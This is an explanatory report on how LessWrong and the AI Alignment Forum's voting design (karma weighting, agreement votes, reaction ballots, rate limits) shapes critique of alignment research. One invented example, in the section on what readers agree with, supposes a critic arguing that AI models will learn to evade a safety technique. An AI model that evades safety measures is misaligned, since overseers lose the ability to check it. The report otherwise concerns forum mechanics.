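# Agreement votes, inline reactions and Alignment Forum membership: how forum design shapes critique

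## How the two forums work and what a critic needs from them

LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum are linked discussion websites where people who work on AI alignment, the problem of making powerful AI systems act in keeping with human values, publish and debate ideas. Much of the informal criticism of alignment research appears in the comments. Both sites run on the same software, whose design affects which objections readers see first, who can make them, and whether someone can disagree without giving a name. Three features affect criticism most directly. Since June 2022, readers have been able to vote on whether they agree with a comment separately from voting on its worth. Since 2023, they have been able to attach labelled reactions to a comment or to a passage in it. On the Alignment Forum, only approved members can publish without review.

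### The two sites

LessWrong is the older and broader site. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety, started it in 2009 as a community blog for readers of his essays on rationality. According to the site's guide for new users, he did so partly because he thought training in rationality would help people think about AI. Its purpose, according to its FAQ, is better reasoning and decision-making, and it accepts posts on almost any topic. A donation-funded nonprofit runs it. Anyone can open an account, but moderators check every newcomer's first post or comment before it appears, and they set a higher bar for newcomers who write about AI.

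The same team launched the Alignment Forum in 2018 as a place for researchers to discuss alignment among themselves. According to the 2021 version of the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments. The LessWrong team maintains the forum, and an independent board with representatives of the main alignment research organisations oversees major decisions. The FAQ justifies having a forum, when the field could rely on journals and conferences, on the grounds that publication is immediate and readers rate quality collectively, which it likens to peer review. On that view, the votes under a post partly serve as a referee's assessment, so what a vote expresses and who casts it matter a good deal.

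Every post and comment on the Alignment Forum automatically appears on LessWrong too, but a LessWrong comment appears on the Alignment Forum only if a member or an administrator promotes it. If a non-member objects to an Alignment Forum post on LessWrong, readers there can see the objection, but people who read only the Alignment Forum won't see it unless someone promotes it.

The sites also keep separate scores. On LessWrong, a post from the Alignment Forum shows its ordinary score and, beside an omega sign, its Alignment Forum score. Every vote on the post changes the ordinary score, but only votes from users with voting rights on the Alignment Forum also change the Alignment Forum score. The Alignment Forum shows only the Alignment Forum score. A LessWrong reader can therefore see when a post has done well with the general readership and poorly with the specialists, or the reverse.

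### Karma

Both sites use "karma" to mean the score of a single post or comment and the running total an author earns from votes on everything they have written.

A reader who likes a comment clicks an up arrow, which adds points to its score, and one who dislikes it clicks a down arrow, which takes points away. The LessWrong team advises people to vote up what they want to see more of and to vote down what they want to see less of, judging the individual text and leaving its author's other writing out of it. A reader with a stronger opinion can hold the button down on a computer, or tap twice on a phone, to cast a strong vote. How many points either kind of vote moves depends on the voter's own karma. The user jimrandomh, in *Vote Strength*, a page of the site's wiki last edited in April 2024, lists the weights, of which these are a selection:

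| Voter's karma | Points per ordinary vote | Points per strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Ordinary votes carry nearly the same weight whoever casts them, but the weight of a strong vote grows roughly with the logarithm of the voter's karma. Above 1,000 karma, a voter needs about ten times as much karma to add another three or four points to a strong vote.

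Weighted voting can give a comment a negative score even when most voters upvoted it. Suppose six readers, each with 500 karma, give a critical comment ordinary upvotes worth 1 point apiece, and one reader with 25,000 karma gives it a strong downvote worth 10 points. Leaving aside the vote that the software casts for the author, the score is 6 − 10 = −4. If the seventh reader had clicked the button instead of holding it, the downvote would have counted for 2 points and the score would be +4. Anyone who hovers over the score can see that seven people voted, but not who they were.

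The FAQ's reason for the weighting is that people who have earned the community's respect should have more influence than new sign-ups. In the discussion of LessWrong's *vote strength*, a later copy of the same table, one user recalled a related motive, to keep a wave of newcomers from swamping the site and its culture. A commenter on *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* (2023), a team member's explanation of how the site slows down heavily downvoted users, objected that holding a button a little longer should not make an opinion count six times as much, and suggested that an ordinary vote might be worth half a strong one.

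Outsiders can't easily tell how often people cast strong votes. One user in the *vote strength* discussion reviewed six weeks of their own voting and found strong votes on no more than one or two per cent of comments, but added that they often vote strongly during community controversies. This is only one person's record, but if others vote the same way, strong votes will be rare across the site and common in threads where people are criticising each other.

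Scores then decide what readers come across. LessWrong's front page ranks recent posts by a formula, borrowed from the technology news site Hacker News, that balances score against age, so that a well-liked post stays near the top for longer. Under a post, high-scoring comments have traditionally come first. One user complained beneath the FAQ that most people read only the top few, so a good comment that arrives late stays near the bottom, where few people can vote for it. (A reply expressed surprise that the team had not already changed the default order.)

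Low scores have a harsher effect. The software collapses badly scored comments, so a reader has to click to open them, and it leaves badly scored posts out of some lists. In the thread under *lesswrong shows you social signals before the comment*, a post about where scores appear on the page, a commenter said that the site hides posts by default at −5, even from the page that lists all posts, and that an early slide below zero practically guarantees that nobody will see them. In an undated thread, *what is the threshold for hide low karma*, one reply guesses −5 and another corrects it to −10 for a daily listing, so the −5 figure is best read as a user's report of how one page behaves. If it is right, one ordinary downvote is enough to hide a post at −4, the score in the sum above.

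### Three problems with a single score

For most of the sites' history, readers who did not want to write a reply could only vote up or down, so they had to use a single vote to show both whether they agreed with a comment and whether they thought it worth reading. The guide for new users points out that a person can want to see more of an argument while disagreeing with it, or can find an argument weak although its conclusion is right. For example, ten readers might think a careful objection to a popular research method is mistaken but well worth discussing and vote it up, while ten others think it is mistaken and vote it down. If all votes have equal weight, the score is zero, the same as for a comment that nobody noticed. The critic cannot tell that all twenty readers disagreed, or that half of them thought the objection worth discussing. Because the score also determines the comment's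 position, every downvote cast purely out of disagreement makes the objection harder to find. The sites added the agreement vote so that readers could express the two judgments separately.

A downvote also comes without a reason. It might mean that the comment is wrong, rude, or repeats a point the community has discussed many times, and the critic can't ask the voter because votes are anonymous. Under *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*, a user whose commenting the site had restricted said that when they stated a correct but little-known fact, nobody asked for evidence, and readers marked their disagreement and then downvoted the comment. This is one person's account of their own comments, but it dates from after the agreement vote was introduced, which suggests that adding a second scale did not by itself lead voters to explain themselves. The designer of the restrictions granted that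 technical points are hard for voters to judge, but saw no simple remedy, because cranks also write comments that look technical. Reactions carry a label and the reader's name, so readers can give a reason without writing a reply.

The other difficulty falls on the researchers whose work draws the comments. A researcher who has to sort through many poor comments to find a useful one may stop looking, and the designer of the restrictions believed that having many confused contributors drives away people doing serious work. The AI Alignment Forum aims to be a place where researchers with a shared technical background can collaborate, and it vets both members and submissions for that reason. A comment under its FAQ describes the intended result as a forum where researchers can trust that everything they read will interest them, even if some good material stays out. These are statements of purpose,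 without a count of how many poor comments researchers faced before. They do show that the forum preferred to risk excluding good material rather than admitting poor material, which can mean that a critic's sound objection never reaches the specialists it concerns.

### What counts as critique, and four questions about it

In this report, critique means a public objection to a claim, an argument or a method. It can be a two-line comment that points out a wrong sign in an equation or a long post against a whole research programme. Private feedback does not count. A downvote alone does not count either, because its effect on the score is public but it does not show which claim the voter objects to. The definition matters because a new forum feature can increase or reduce critique. It may prompt an objection from someone who would otherwise only have downvoted, or it may give someone who would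 have written three paragraphs an easier way to register dissent.

Four questions help to tell these effects apart: who may object, what effort or risk objecting involves, who sees the objection, and whether readers can identify its author and target. Karma alone determines some of the answers, and the later features changed them.

On LessWrong, nearly anyone can post criticism once a moderator has approved their first contribution. But authors with more than 50 karma can delete comments on their personal blog posts and ban users from commenting on them, and authors with more than 2,000 can do the same on posts that moderators have placed on the front page. A public log records these deletions and bans, so an author who removes a critic's comment risks some damage to their reputation.

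Objecting takes time, and a critic whose objections are downvoted can also lose the ability to post often. Under the limits in force in January 2025, a user with less than 5 karma may write three comments a day and two posts a week. A user with negative karma may write one comment a day and one post every two weeks. The strictest limit on comments is one a week, and it applies only to users with a negative total, a score of −30 or worse on recent contributions over the past month, and at least five different downvoters. The requirement for several downvoters is meant to stop one angry person from silencing another. The basic limit for negative karma has no such requirement, so under the published rule one strong downvote from an established user could be enough to restrict a newcomer. A member of the team, answering a complaint, denied that a single downvote could do this.

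People disagree about whether such burdens fall on critics in particular. The designer of the limits argued that well-argued dissent usually earns many upvotes, and cited as evidence that Holden Karnofsky's critical *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* was for a long time the most upvoted post on the site. In *the commenting restrictions on lesswrong seem bad*, someone writing for the team likewise said that people who blame their downvotes on controversial views have usually written something poor, whether or not it was also controversial. A user replied that this was generally true but that the downvoting in this case looked tribal. None of them counted votes systematically. But by the designer's own account, weak comments that side with the consensus tend to gain a few points, while weak comments against it tend to lose a few. If that is accurate, voters penalize critics for lapses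 in quality that they overlook in supporters. A team member believed that the limits affected very few people, but still meant to check. They conceded that even rare penalties can discourage others in ways that nobody measures, though they thought this less likely with a penalty as mild as a rate limit.

Who sees an objection depends on both its score and the site where it appears, and the site can matter more. An objection at the top of the comments on LessWrong may have thousands of readers but not appear on the Alignment Forum, where the researcher whose work it criticises may do most of their reading.

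A written comment shows a username, often a pseudonym, and can quote the sentence it criticizes. A vote shows neither a name nor a passage, and it applies to the whole comment even if the comment makes several claims. Vote weights do reveal a little about strong voters. If a score drops by ten points in a single step, the voter had at least 25,000 karma, and in a quiet thread with two or three participants that may be enough for the critic to guess who it was.

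## The trials of voting on several scales before June 2022

LessWrong users argued about whether a vote may express disagreement long before the site gave them a separate way to express it. In *Positivist's guide to voting*, an early discussion of what votes are for, one commenter proposed that readers vote up whatever they want to see at the top of the page. That rule does not settle whether a reader should want a well-argued mistake there. At one time the site's FAQ asked people not to vote solely on whether they agreed with a conclusion, but allowed it in some cases, such as proposals to change the site. One user complained that this gave voters too much leeway. *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*, an essay on why online communities decay, was more concerned about readers who held back. It advised those who wanted to downvote a comment that seemed poor, but feared that they only disliked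 its conclusion or its author, to trust themselves.

### The case for a second vote

If readers vote by agreement, a comment's score depends on how popular its conclusion is. Suppose seven of ten readers hold one view, three hold the opposite view, and each casts a one-point vote. A comment defending the majority view scores 7 − 3 = 4, and an equally good comment against it scores 3 − 7 = −4. One user said this rewards people for common views and punishes them for uncommon ones, which can produce an echo chamber. The user still thought it was valuable to know whether people agreed, so they wanted one vote for "more of this" or "less of this" and another for agreement.

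While the site was still under construction, a user had already recommended separate votes for quality and agreement above any other feature. They expected good but unpopular comments to rise, because voters could give their opinion without pushing a comment down. In *Positivist's guide to voting*, a commenter who seems to have had some say in the site's priorities called the idea a "brilliant suggestion" but said that nobody had time to program it.

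Some users doubted that people could judge a comment's quality separately from whether they agreed with it. One user rated comments by whether the idea in them added to their understanding, and thought quality and agreement were closely connected for everyone. Another asked what it would mean to call someone's reasoning valid and still disagree with it. One possible answer is that the reader rejects a premise, or knows of evidence that the writer left out. A third user pointed to a bias that a second vote might not remove. Readers who accept physicalism, the view that everything is physical, may quickly fault an argument against it for ignoring a well-known reply, but may have no such objection ready for an equally weak argument in its favour. They would then sincerely give the first argument a lower rating for quality, when the real difference was that they disagreed with it.

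*Thoughts on voting as approve/disapprove and agree/disagree*, a comment written when the site had only one score, contains the fullest early design. The writer often felt torn between upvoting a comment to encourage its author and downvoting it to keep other readers from believing something false. They thought that voting by agreement limited intellectual diversity, since the most valuable comments were probably those that argued rigorously for unpopular positions. They proposed showing readers separate scores for approval and agreement, with only approval affecting karma and the order of comments. They considered labelled reactions instead, but worried that these would clutter threads and make them harder to scan. They thought the whole idea would most likely prove too complicated to be worthwhile.

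If a system totals upvotes and disagreement votes separately and a comment has many of each, nobody can tell whether the same people cast both. Readers may have upvoted the comment despite disagreeing with it, or one group may have upvoted it while another disagreed. Someone who raised this problem in a reply wanted a "disagree and upvote" button, so that a reader could express both at once.

### Two scales under a contentious post

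The team first tried voting on several scales in a thread that was likely to be heated. *Occupational Infohazards*, which LessWrong's index of posts on *information hazards* dates to 18 December 2021, is a long post by the user jessicata about her experience at and around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that taught reasoning skills. According to jessicata, her previous post on the subject had more than 200 points until the writer Scott Alexander criticised it in a comment. By the time she wrote the follow-up, the earlier post had fallen to 61 and his comment had risen to 382. Readers had only one kind of vote, so no one could tell from the 382 points how many accepted his account and how many just wanted others to see it.

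A moderator's comment under the new post announced that readers could now rate each comment there on two scales:

- "Overall" asked for the reader's general feeling about the comment, including whether it contributed to the conversation and whether the reader wanted more like it.
- "Agreement" asked whether the reader agreed with the comment's position.

Only the overall score affected the author's karma and the order of the comments. The team wanted to learn how the change affected the quality of conversation, and what it was like to vote this way and to skim a thread with two sets of numbers. It described the trial as one of several and did not promise to keep agreement votes permanently.

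One reader objected that a post discussing suicide and psychosis was the wrong place for an experiment, and suspected that the team had chosen it because of its content. The reply was that jessicata had agreed beforehand, and that the team wanted a better system because threads like this tended to go badly under the old system. The thread was therefore a relevant but unusual test. Many readers had no first-hand knowledge of the events. One reader said they had been more reluctant to agree than to upvote because the discussion mostly concerned conversations they hadn't heard. Another, who often found comments merely "OK", was casting many more agreement votes than overall votes.

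A user called Duncan had expected the scales in the opposite order, with agreement on the left and good standards of argument on the right. Another user replied that swapping them would lead people to register agreement by accident when they meant to cast an ordinary vote. A third user then used the system as the team intended, upvoting Duncan's comment as helpful feedback but marking disagreement with it because they didn't think swapping the buttons would help.

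Duncan's comment also showed how unclear "agree" could be. Viliam, another user, asked whether agreeing with it would mean "yes, Duncan did expect that" or "I expected that too". Others pointed out that a long comment makes several claims, and one agreement score can't show which of them readers accept. A critic who raises three objections to a method and receives an agreement score of −5 can't tell from the score whether readers reject all three or accept two and strongly reject the third.

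Several people described how it felt to receive the new votes. One had mentioned a display bug and felt a small sting on seeing a disagreement vote, until they realised that the voter probably didn't have the same bug. Another compared the pair of scores to a complex number, such as 37+8i, and said that 37−8i felt positive too. Someone else wrote a script to total each commenter's overall and agreement scores in the thread and compared the results. These totals could show whose comments attracted more agreement than approval, but not whether the new system had improved the discussion.

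The team later used the two scales in other threads. In one, the site had hidden a heavily downvoted comment, although the comment opened with a warning that its advice probably ran against the LessWrong consensus. A user asked for the second vote so that people could mark disagreement without hiding the advice. One of the downvoters accepted the point and withdrew a strong downvote, but still wanted to record their "highly sincere disagreement". The team then added the second scale to the thread. In this one case, a reader stopped suppressing an unpopular comment once someone had pointed out the difference between disagreeing with it and hiding it.

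### Four more scales and four reactions

About two weeks after jessicata's post, the team tried a much more elaborate system. On 3 January 2022, jimrandomh (2022) introduced "reaction-ballot voting" in *Open Thread*, the site's monthly thread for miscellaneous comments. Readers kept the ordinary vote and gained four more scales, on which the software weighted votes by the voter's karma as usual. They could also add any of four emoji: a raised eyebrow for skepticism, a party popper for enthusiasm, a heart for empathy and a startled face for surprise. Only the ordinary vote changed the author's karma.

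The table lists the scales and the scores of one comment by Zach Stein-Perlman. The questions for the four new scales paraphrase how MikkW, a regular user, understood those scales. Other users understood some of them differently.

| Label on the comment | Choices | What the voter judges | Example score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary karma) | Upvote or downvote | Is the comment good overall? | 47 |
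| Truth | True or false | Is what it says true? | 4 |
| Aim | Hits the mark or misses the point | Does it bear on the conversation? | 12 |
| Clarity | Clear or muddled | Can a reader follow the thought? | 19 |
| Seeking | Seeks truth or seeks conflict | Does the writer reason in a way that tends to find the truth? | 8 |

The highest-scoring comment in the thread was Stein-Perlman's attack on the new system. Its 47 points suggest that readers wanted others to see it. The 19 for Clarity means that votes for "clear" outweighed votes for "muddled" by 19 points. The 4 for Truth is harder to interpret. It could have come from two readers whose ordinary votes counted double, with nobody dissenting, or from votes for "true" worth 20 points and votes for "false" worth 16. Stein-Perlman was mostly reporting a dislike, so many readers may have found nothing to call true or false. The comment also scored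 6 for skepticism, 4 for empathy and 2 for surprise. The skepticism score might mean that readers doubted his complaint, or that they shared his doubts about the experiment.

One reply shows how far the scales could diverge. In it, \_\_nobody largely agreed with Stein-Perlman but thought the system would suit newcomers. The reply had 20 points of ordinary karma and 2 for Truth, but −6 for Aim and −9 for Seeking. If the vote weights were the same then as in the site's later table, a single strong vote from someone with 10,000 karma could have produced the −9. Yet anyone who saw that score might have concluded that readers in general thought \_\_nobody was seeking conflict.

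### What users made of the ballot

According to jimrandomh, the design was partly educational. The ballot appeared whenever someone moved the pointer over the vote buttons, and its labels were meant to teach readers what the team considered a good comment, even if they seldom voted. He called the selection a first draft and said a big uncertainty was whether the extra complexity would be a problem.

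Many of the replies suggested that voting on several scales would be a burden. Stein-Perlman said that voting and reading both took longer, and that the extra scores told him very little beyond what he could learn from the comment itself. He also expected to write worse comments if he had to keep thinking about how to make readers find them true, well aimed, clear and truth-seeking. If the site adopted the system generally, he wanted a setting that hid everything except karma. Another user, gjm, counted nine decisions per comment instead of one, and found that all the new ones took substantially more thought. Measure observed that it is easy to write a comment that is good on balance but hard to write one that does well on every scale. Measure expected to write fewer but better comments as a result, so the fear of being graded could also count in the system's favor. Even if comments improved,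 though, a forum that depends on unpaid critics could lose some objections because nobody bothers to post them.

Commenters also criticized the choice of scales. In *Open Thread—Jan 2022 [Vote Experiment!]* (2022), the fuller text of the discussion, MondSemmel argued that the four scales and the ordinary vote overlapped too much to deserve separate scores, and suggested two or three scales at most. MondSemmel also thought that voters who chose "seeks conflict" were accusing the writer of bad intentions, whereas an angry face would at least partly describe the voter's own state of mind. MikkW replied that the scales could overlap as long as each added something, but had trouble telling "hits the mark" from "true". MikkW also noticed that a score disappeared when it came to zero, so a comment whose truth readers hotly disputed looked the same as one nobody had rated for truth.

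MikkW and John_Maxwell both wanted "agree" and "disagree" in place of "true" and "false". John_Maxwell argued that agreement depends on the reader as well as the comment, while a vote of "false" implies that the voter knows better than the writer, who has probably thought about the matter more. The user hamnox preferred "true" and "false", arguing that on a site devoted to accurate beliefs, whether a claim is true is a relevant measure of quality and whether readers agree with it is not.

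Some users defended the system. Alex Vermillion enjoyed using it and hoped it would separate true comments from pleasant ones. Someone who got −10 for being a jerk under a single vote might instead get 20 points for seeking conflict and 10 for truth. Vermillion expected a halo effect, in which readers who like a comment rate it highly on everything, but thought partly correlated scores would still be better than a single vote that combined every judgment. Joe Rocca liked being able to mark slight hostility that didn't justify a written complaint. The user \_\_nobody argued that the scales would help newcomers, because most comments get few votes and no replies, so their authors learn little, and clicking a few buttons takes less work than writing a reply. He suggested letting newcomers switch the scales on for their own comments to signal that they wanted feedback.

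The thread was a weak test of how the ballot affected discussion, because participants were thinking about the ballot itself. At one point gjm could find only one comment that was neither about the voting system nor deleted. The participants' reports are therefore better evidence of how much effort the ballot took to use than of how it would affect an ordinary argument about research.

In June 2022 the team adopted a vote for agreement alongside karma for all new comment threads. The announcement said that the team had already used this version in more than fifteen threads, and its author's impression was that it had worked as hoped and helped people communicate better about the truth. The team's reasons for preferring it to the January ballot have to be inferred. jimrandomh had singled out complexity as the risk, and the most common complaints were about the number of decisions and the overlap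 between scales. The simpler version added only a vote on agreement, which users had been requesting since the site's early days. Even MikkW, who defended the January ballot, partly preferred the earlier trial. But with the simpler version, a critic whose objection received a low agreement score could no longer tell from the votes whether readers thought it false or beside the point.

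## The agreement vote of June 2022

The LessWrong team announced the agreement vote on 24 June 2022, according to a list of links under *Open Thread—Jan 2022 [Vote Experiment!]*. In the announcement, Ben, a member of the team, gave personal reasons for wanting the change, and the team asked users for feedback over the next week or two. Users' long replies set out most of the arguments for and against the feature.

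### The rules

Each new comment has two sets of buttons. The left set casts the karma vote, which works as before, and the right set casts the agreement vote. On each scale a reader has five options: a strong or ordinary vote in favour, a strong or ordinary vote against, or no vote. The two votes are independent, so there are 25 possible combinations. For example, a reader might give a strong upvote and an ordinary disagreement vote to an excellent argument for something they doubt.

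The software weights agreement votes by the voter's karma, as it does karma votes, and adds them up to produce the agreement score. As in the trials, this score doesn't affect the author's karma or the order of the comments, so an author whose comments get agreement but no upvotes gains no extra voting weight. One user reported an apparent exception to the ordering rule as a bug. When they opened a link to a particular thread, they found a comment with 2 karma and an agreement score of 1 above a comment with 8 karma and an agreement score of 0.

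The software casts an ordinary karma upvote on behalf of each comment's author but leaves the agreement vote blank. Authors may agree with their own comments, though one user wanted the team to disable this. They argued that a strong karma vote for one's own comment at least signals that the author especially wants people to see it, while a strong agreement vote seemed to signal nothing.

Posts did not get an agreement vote, which puzzled one user at launch. A commenter on *The Perils of Popularity*, a later essay that describes LessWrong's voting as a popularity contest, suggested adding one so that readers could disagree with a post without also voting to keep it off the front page. The team does not appear to have done so since. A long post against a whole research programme therefore gets one score, where even a two-line comment gets two, and its author has to guess whether a low score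 means that readers thought the post was bad or only that they thought it was wrong.

### How the second vote can help a critic

Ben's reasons mostly concerned how other people would interpret a vote. *Add Agree/Disagree Voting*, a proposal to bring the feature to a debating forum called The Motte, quotes several of them. Ben felt freer to upvote a good comment that seemed wrong or uncertain, because nobody would take the upvote as a claim that the comment was true. Ben could also strongly agree with a position without giving more karma to someone who had merely repeated it at length. One of Ben's examples was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Many people have valuable but incompatible ideas about how AGI will develop, and Ben wanted them to receive karma and attention without the votes implying that the site was confident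 in every one of their ideas.

Ben also expected downvotes to become clearer. When there is only one vote, a reader who downvotes a comment for belittling other people may seem to be punishing an unfashionable opinion, and others who share the opinion may keep quiet. A separate agreement vote lets the reader downvote the comment while agreeing with it or leaving the agreement vote blank.

An invented example shows how much a critic stands to gain. Suppose again that ten readers have one-point votes. Seven reject a comment's claim that a popular method of testing AI models is unsound, and three accept it. If each reader has only one vote and uses it to express agreement, the score is −4, as before.

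With separate karma and agreement votes, the agreement score is still −4, but karma can differ. Suppose the three who accept the conclusion upvote the comment, five of the other seven upvote it because they find the argument worth reading, and the remaining two cast no karma vote. Karma is then 3 + 5 = 8. The comment rises in the thread, its author earns 8 karma, and readers can see from the agreement score that most voters were unconvinced. If all seven instead downvote the comment because they disagree, karma is 3 − 7 = −4, and the critic is no better off than with a single vote.

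| How the seven who disagree use the karma vote | Karma | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Five upvote, two abstain | 8 | −4 |
| All seven abstain | 3 | −4 |
| Two upvote, five downvote | 0 | −4 |
| All seven downvote | −4 | −4 |

The three supporters are assumed to upvote in every case in the table, so whether the critic benefits depends on the readers who disagree. The software lets those readers separate the two judgments but cannot make them do so.

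In the announcement, Ben claimed that this separation was already happening. He said that some comments that would once have been heavily downvoted now had positive karma and very negative agreement scores. He declined to identify them, to avoid singling out individuals, so outsiders cannot check how many there were or whether any criticised alignment research. One documented case comes from the launch discussion. Duncan, who had commented on the layout of the scales in the first trial, reported that one of his comments there, a complaint about the voting system, had +8 karma and −9 agreement. Readers had kept it visible even though they disagreed with it.

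The opposite pattern, high agreement with low karma, can be harder for an author to understand. In *In a world where we have reacts, do you prefer to keep agreement voting?*, part of the 2023 discussion of reactions, one user described combining an agreement vote with a karma downvote to mean "true but unhelpful". The user said that people who write such comments usually have trouble understanding this, because they often don't see how a comment can be right and still contribute nothing. The user wanted a labelled reaction with that meaning.

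### What a reader agrees or disagrees with

Duncan had hoped for one vote on whether a comment was true and another on whether it was a good addition to the conversation. He did not think "agree" would teach readers to separate a claim's truth from their wish to promote it. Someone who replied, seemingly from the team, saw little difference between "true" and "agree", and preferred "agree" only because, like "approve", it describes something the voter does. They offered to have the explanatory text ask whether the comment's content was true.

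Another user gave an example in which disagreeing with a statement differs from calling it false. If someone writes "I see a parrot", a reader in another room might disagree, in the sense of seeing no parrot, without having any reason to think the report is false. When a claim does not depend on who makes it, agreeing with it is the same as calling it true. Much technical criticism is like this, such as the claim that a proof contains an error. But a researcher who writes "I have never found this method useful" might receive disagreement votes from people who believe the report but have found the method useful themselves.

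One sceptic thought that no choice of words would help. They said that voters interpret a button differently from one another and from the people who read the scores, that these interpretations change over time, and that people may not even vote in the way they believe they do. They concluded that such votes could measure nothing subtler than "boo" or "yay". If that were entirely right, though, the two scores would nearly always have the same sign, and Duncan's +8 and −9 would be hard to explain. At least some voters must have been using the two buttons for different purposes, even if those purposes varied between voters. The reply in the thread argued only that clear labels are worth having anyway, because an author can more easily dismiss a vote from someone who has plainly misused the button.

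The problem of comments that make several claims had already come up in the trials, and some users tried to solve it in the launch discussion. One posted a comment and then added each of its claims as a separate reply, so that people could vote on them individually. This needs no new software, but it makes more work for the commenter and fills the thread with fragments. Another user suggested letting readers highlight passages and mark how probable they thought each one was. That user noticed that their own suggestion made several claims, which a single agreement vote could not have separated.

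One user proposed letting a post's author choose one claim for readers to vote on. Someone objected that this could create a false impression of consensus. Eliezer Yudkowsky had recently published a post listing many reasons to expect AGI to be lethal. If he had chosen the claim that AGI carries at least a 50 per cent risk of extinction, many readers might have agreed with it. Anyone glancing at the score would then have thought those readers accepted the whole post, although it made many more detailed claims and put the risk higher.

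Even when a comment makes a single claim, the commenter learns less from a disagreement vote than from an agreement vote. If someone writes that blue is the best colour, a reader who agrees also thinks blue is best, but a reader who disagrees may prefer red, rank blue second, or think that no colour is best. Similarly, a critic who says that a safety technique will fail because models will learn to evade it can't tell from a disagreement vote whether the voter expects the technique to work or to fail for some other reason.

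A defender of the new system drew the opposite conclusion from comments that contain several claims. They argued that a completely mistaken comment may still introduce a useful idea, and that a comment with an obvious error can also make a good point, so it is natural to upvote such comments while disagreeing with them.

### What the sum leaves out

An agreement score does not show how many people voted. One user saw a comment reach −10 from a single vote and called the result utterly unintuitive, if not absurd. Only a strong vote from someone with very high karma could do that, but an author who sees −10 may well assume that ten people disagreed.

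As with the Truth score in the January trial, a low total can mean that few people voted or that many split almost evenly. One user argued that this may not matter much for karma, since a comment with a low total deserves little prominence whether readers were split or just uninterested. For agreement, they wanted to know how people with an opinion divided, because having no opinion isn't a vote against. They suggested displaying the total beside the number of votes, or dividing one by the other.

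GreaterWrong, an alternative website for reading and using LessWrong, adopted a version of this idea. It shows how many people agreed and how many disagreed. In the example its developer posted, the display showed 10:1, and hovering over it revealed a weighted total of 19. The ratio counts every voter equally and makes a lone objector easy to spot. Two readers of the same comment may also get different impressions of how it was received, depending on which website they use.

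Neither display shows whether the same people upvoted a comment and disagreed with it. In the example with ten voters, eight upvoted the comment and seven disagreed with it. At least 8 + 7 − 10 = 5 must have done both, so the critic could be sure that some of the people who disagreed still valued the comment. This calculation requires the number of votes in each direction, but LessWrong shows weighted sums. Duncan, who could not compare his +8 with his −9, said he might have minded less if he had at least known how many people had voted on each scale.

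Duncan's own design would have settled the question by making readers cast both votes with one click. It had four buttons arranged like the points of a compass, one for each combination of good or bad with true or false, and readers could hold a button down for a strong vote. Two strengths in four directions, plus not voting, make nine possible states, compared with 25 under the system the team adopted. Readers could no longer upvote a comment without also judging whether it was true, an option that matters a good deal in technical discussion. Someone who appreciates an expert's explanation of an unfamiliar subject may want to upvote it without claiming to know whether it is correct. Another user feared that combining the votes would lead people to reward comments for stating what most readers already believed.

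Users were divided on which design took less effort. After a couple of days with the new system, one came to favor a single click, because moving the pointer between two places was a nuisance. Another found it easier to make one decision, forget about it and then make the other. A third disliked having to think about the difference between the two judgments for every comment, and planned to ignore the new buttons if the team kept them.

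### Ranking, replies and discouraged authors

Some users thought that agreement ought to affect which comments people see first. One had always voted by multiplying how glad they were that someone had written a comment by how much they agreed with it. Other things being equal, they would rather recommend a comment that was right. This policy is reasonable in a thread where somebody has asked a factual question. Someone who replied accepted that point but expected correct answers to earn upvotes in such threads anyway, and thought it made more sense to reward new information in open-ended discussions. Another person wanted to reward reasoning that tends to lead towards the truth, and thought that ranking comments by agreement would come closer to creating an echo chamber.

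The first user replied that these distinctions might satisfy readers but did not help someone casting a vote, because in practice "true" was hard to separate from "likely to lead to the truth", and "I agree" from "I want to see this on the site". Someone suggested a compromise in which each post's author would decide how much agreement should count in the comments below it. A critic posting to a hostile audience could then rank replies by karma alone, and someone asking a question could give more weight to agreement. One respondent favoured using such a setting to order comments but not to award karma.

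Because agreement votes don't affect ranking, one user pointed out, somebody who wants to promote the views they agree with has little reason to stop using the karma vote to do so. The team was relying on readers to give up that influence. The same user also expected people to vote strategically. Someone who slightly disagrees with a comment, but thinks that −10 is too harsh, might vote "agree" to bring the score closer to what they think it should be.

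Critics worried more that people might click a button to disagree when they would otherwise have written a reply. One user liked the old system because they had to write a comment to disagree. This made them work out what they objected to, which they thought was only fair to an author who had put effort into a comment. They expected that clicking a disagreement button would satisfy them enough that they wouldn't write a reply. *Lauren Maria's Shortform* later made much the same complaint on the Effective Altruism Forum, which had copied the feature.

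Some older evidence suggests that disapproval and written replies go together. *Experiment changing minds vs preaching to the choir*, a proposal to change how LessWrong ranks contributions, reports that articles with −1 karma drew an average of about 20 comments, compared with about 9 for articles with +1. The proposal takes this as a sign that people can get more replies by writing things most readers dislike. But a controversial subject might attract both downvotes and comments, so the figures do not establish that disapproval causes replies. They also concern articles, which have no agreement vote. Testing whether the agreement vote displaces rebuttals would require counting replies to unpopular comments before and after June 2022.

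In a 2023 discussion of votes and reactions, a LessWrong developer partly answered the complaint. People tend to compare a vote with the ideal of a thoughtful reply, the developer said, but readers are busy and often would not have written anything. On that account, some disagreement votes replace silence and tell an author a little more than they would have known. Others may replace a few sentences that would have explained what was wrong, and only these votes reduce critique.

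Duncan felt most strongly about receiving the scores. Seeing the scores on one of his comments gave him an impulse never to comment on the site again, which ordinary downvotes did not. If the vote measured truth, a score of −17 on a comment full of true statements would upset him. If it only measured how far he differed from other readers, he expected much of what he wrote to carry a permanent reminder of that difference. He predicted he would take part less.

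One participant suggested that the difference came from people's past experience of the site. Someone who trusts the general opinion there can read "upvoted but disagreed with" as a compliment, while someone who often feels misunderstood may take the same scores as an anonymous official verdict that their view is false. Duncan, who had often felt attacked or deliberately misread on LessWrong, found this description accurate. This is relevant to who criticises, because people with minority views are likely to receive more disagreement votes, and some of them may have had similar experiences.

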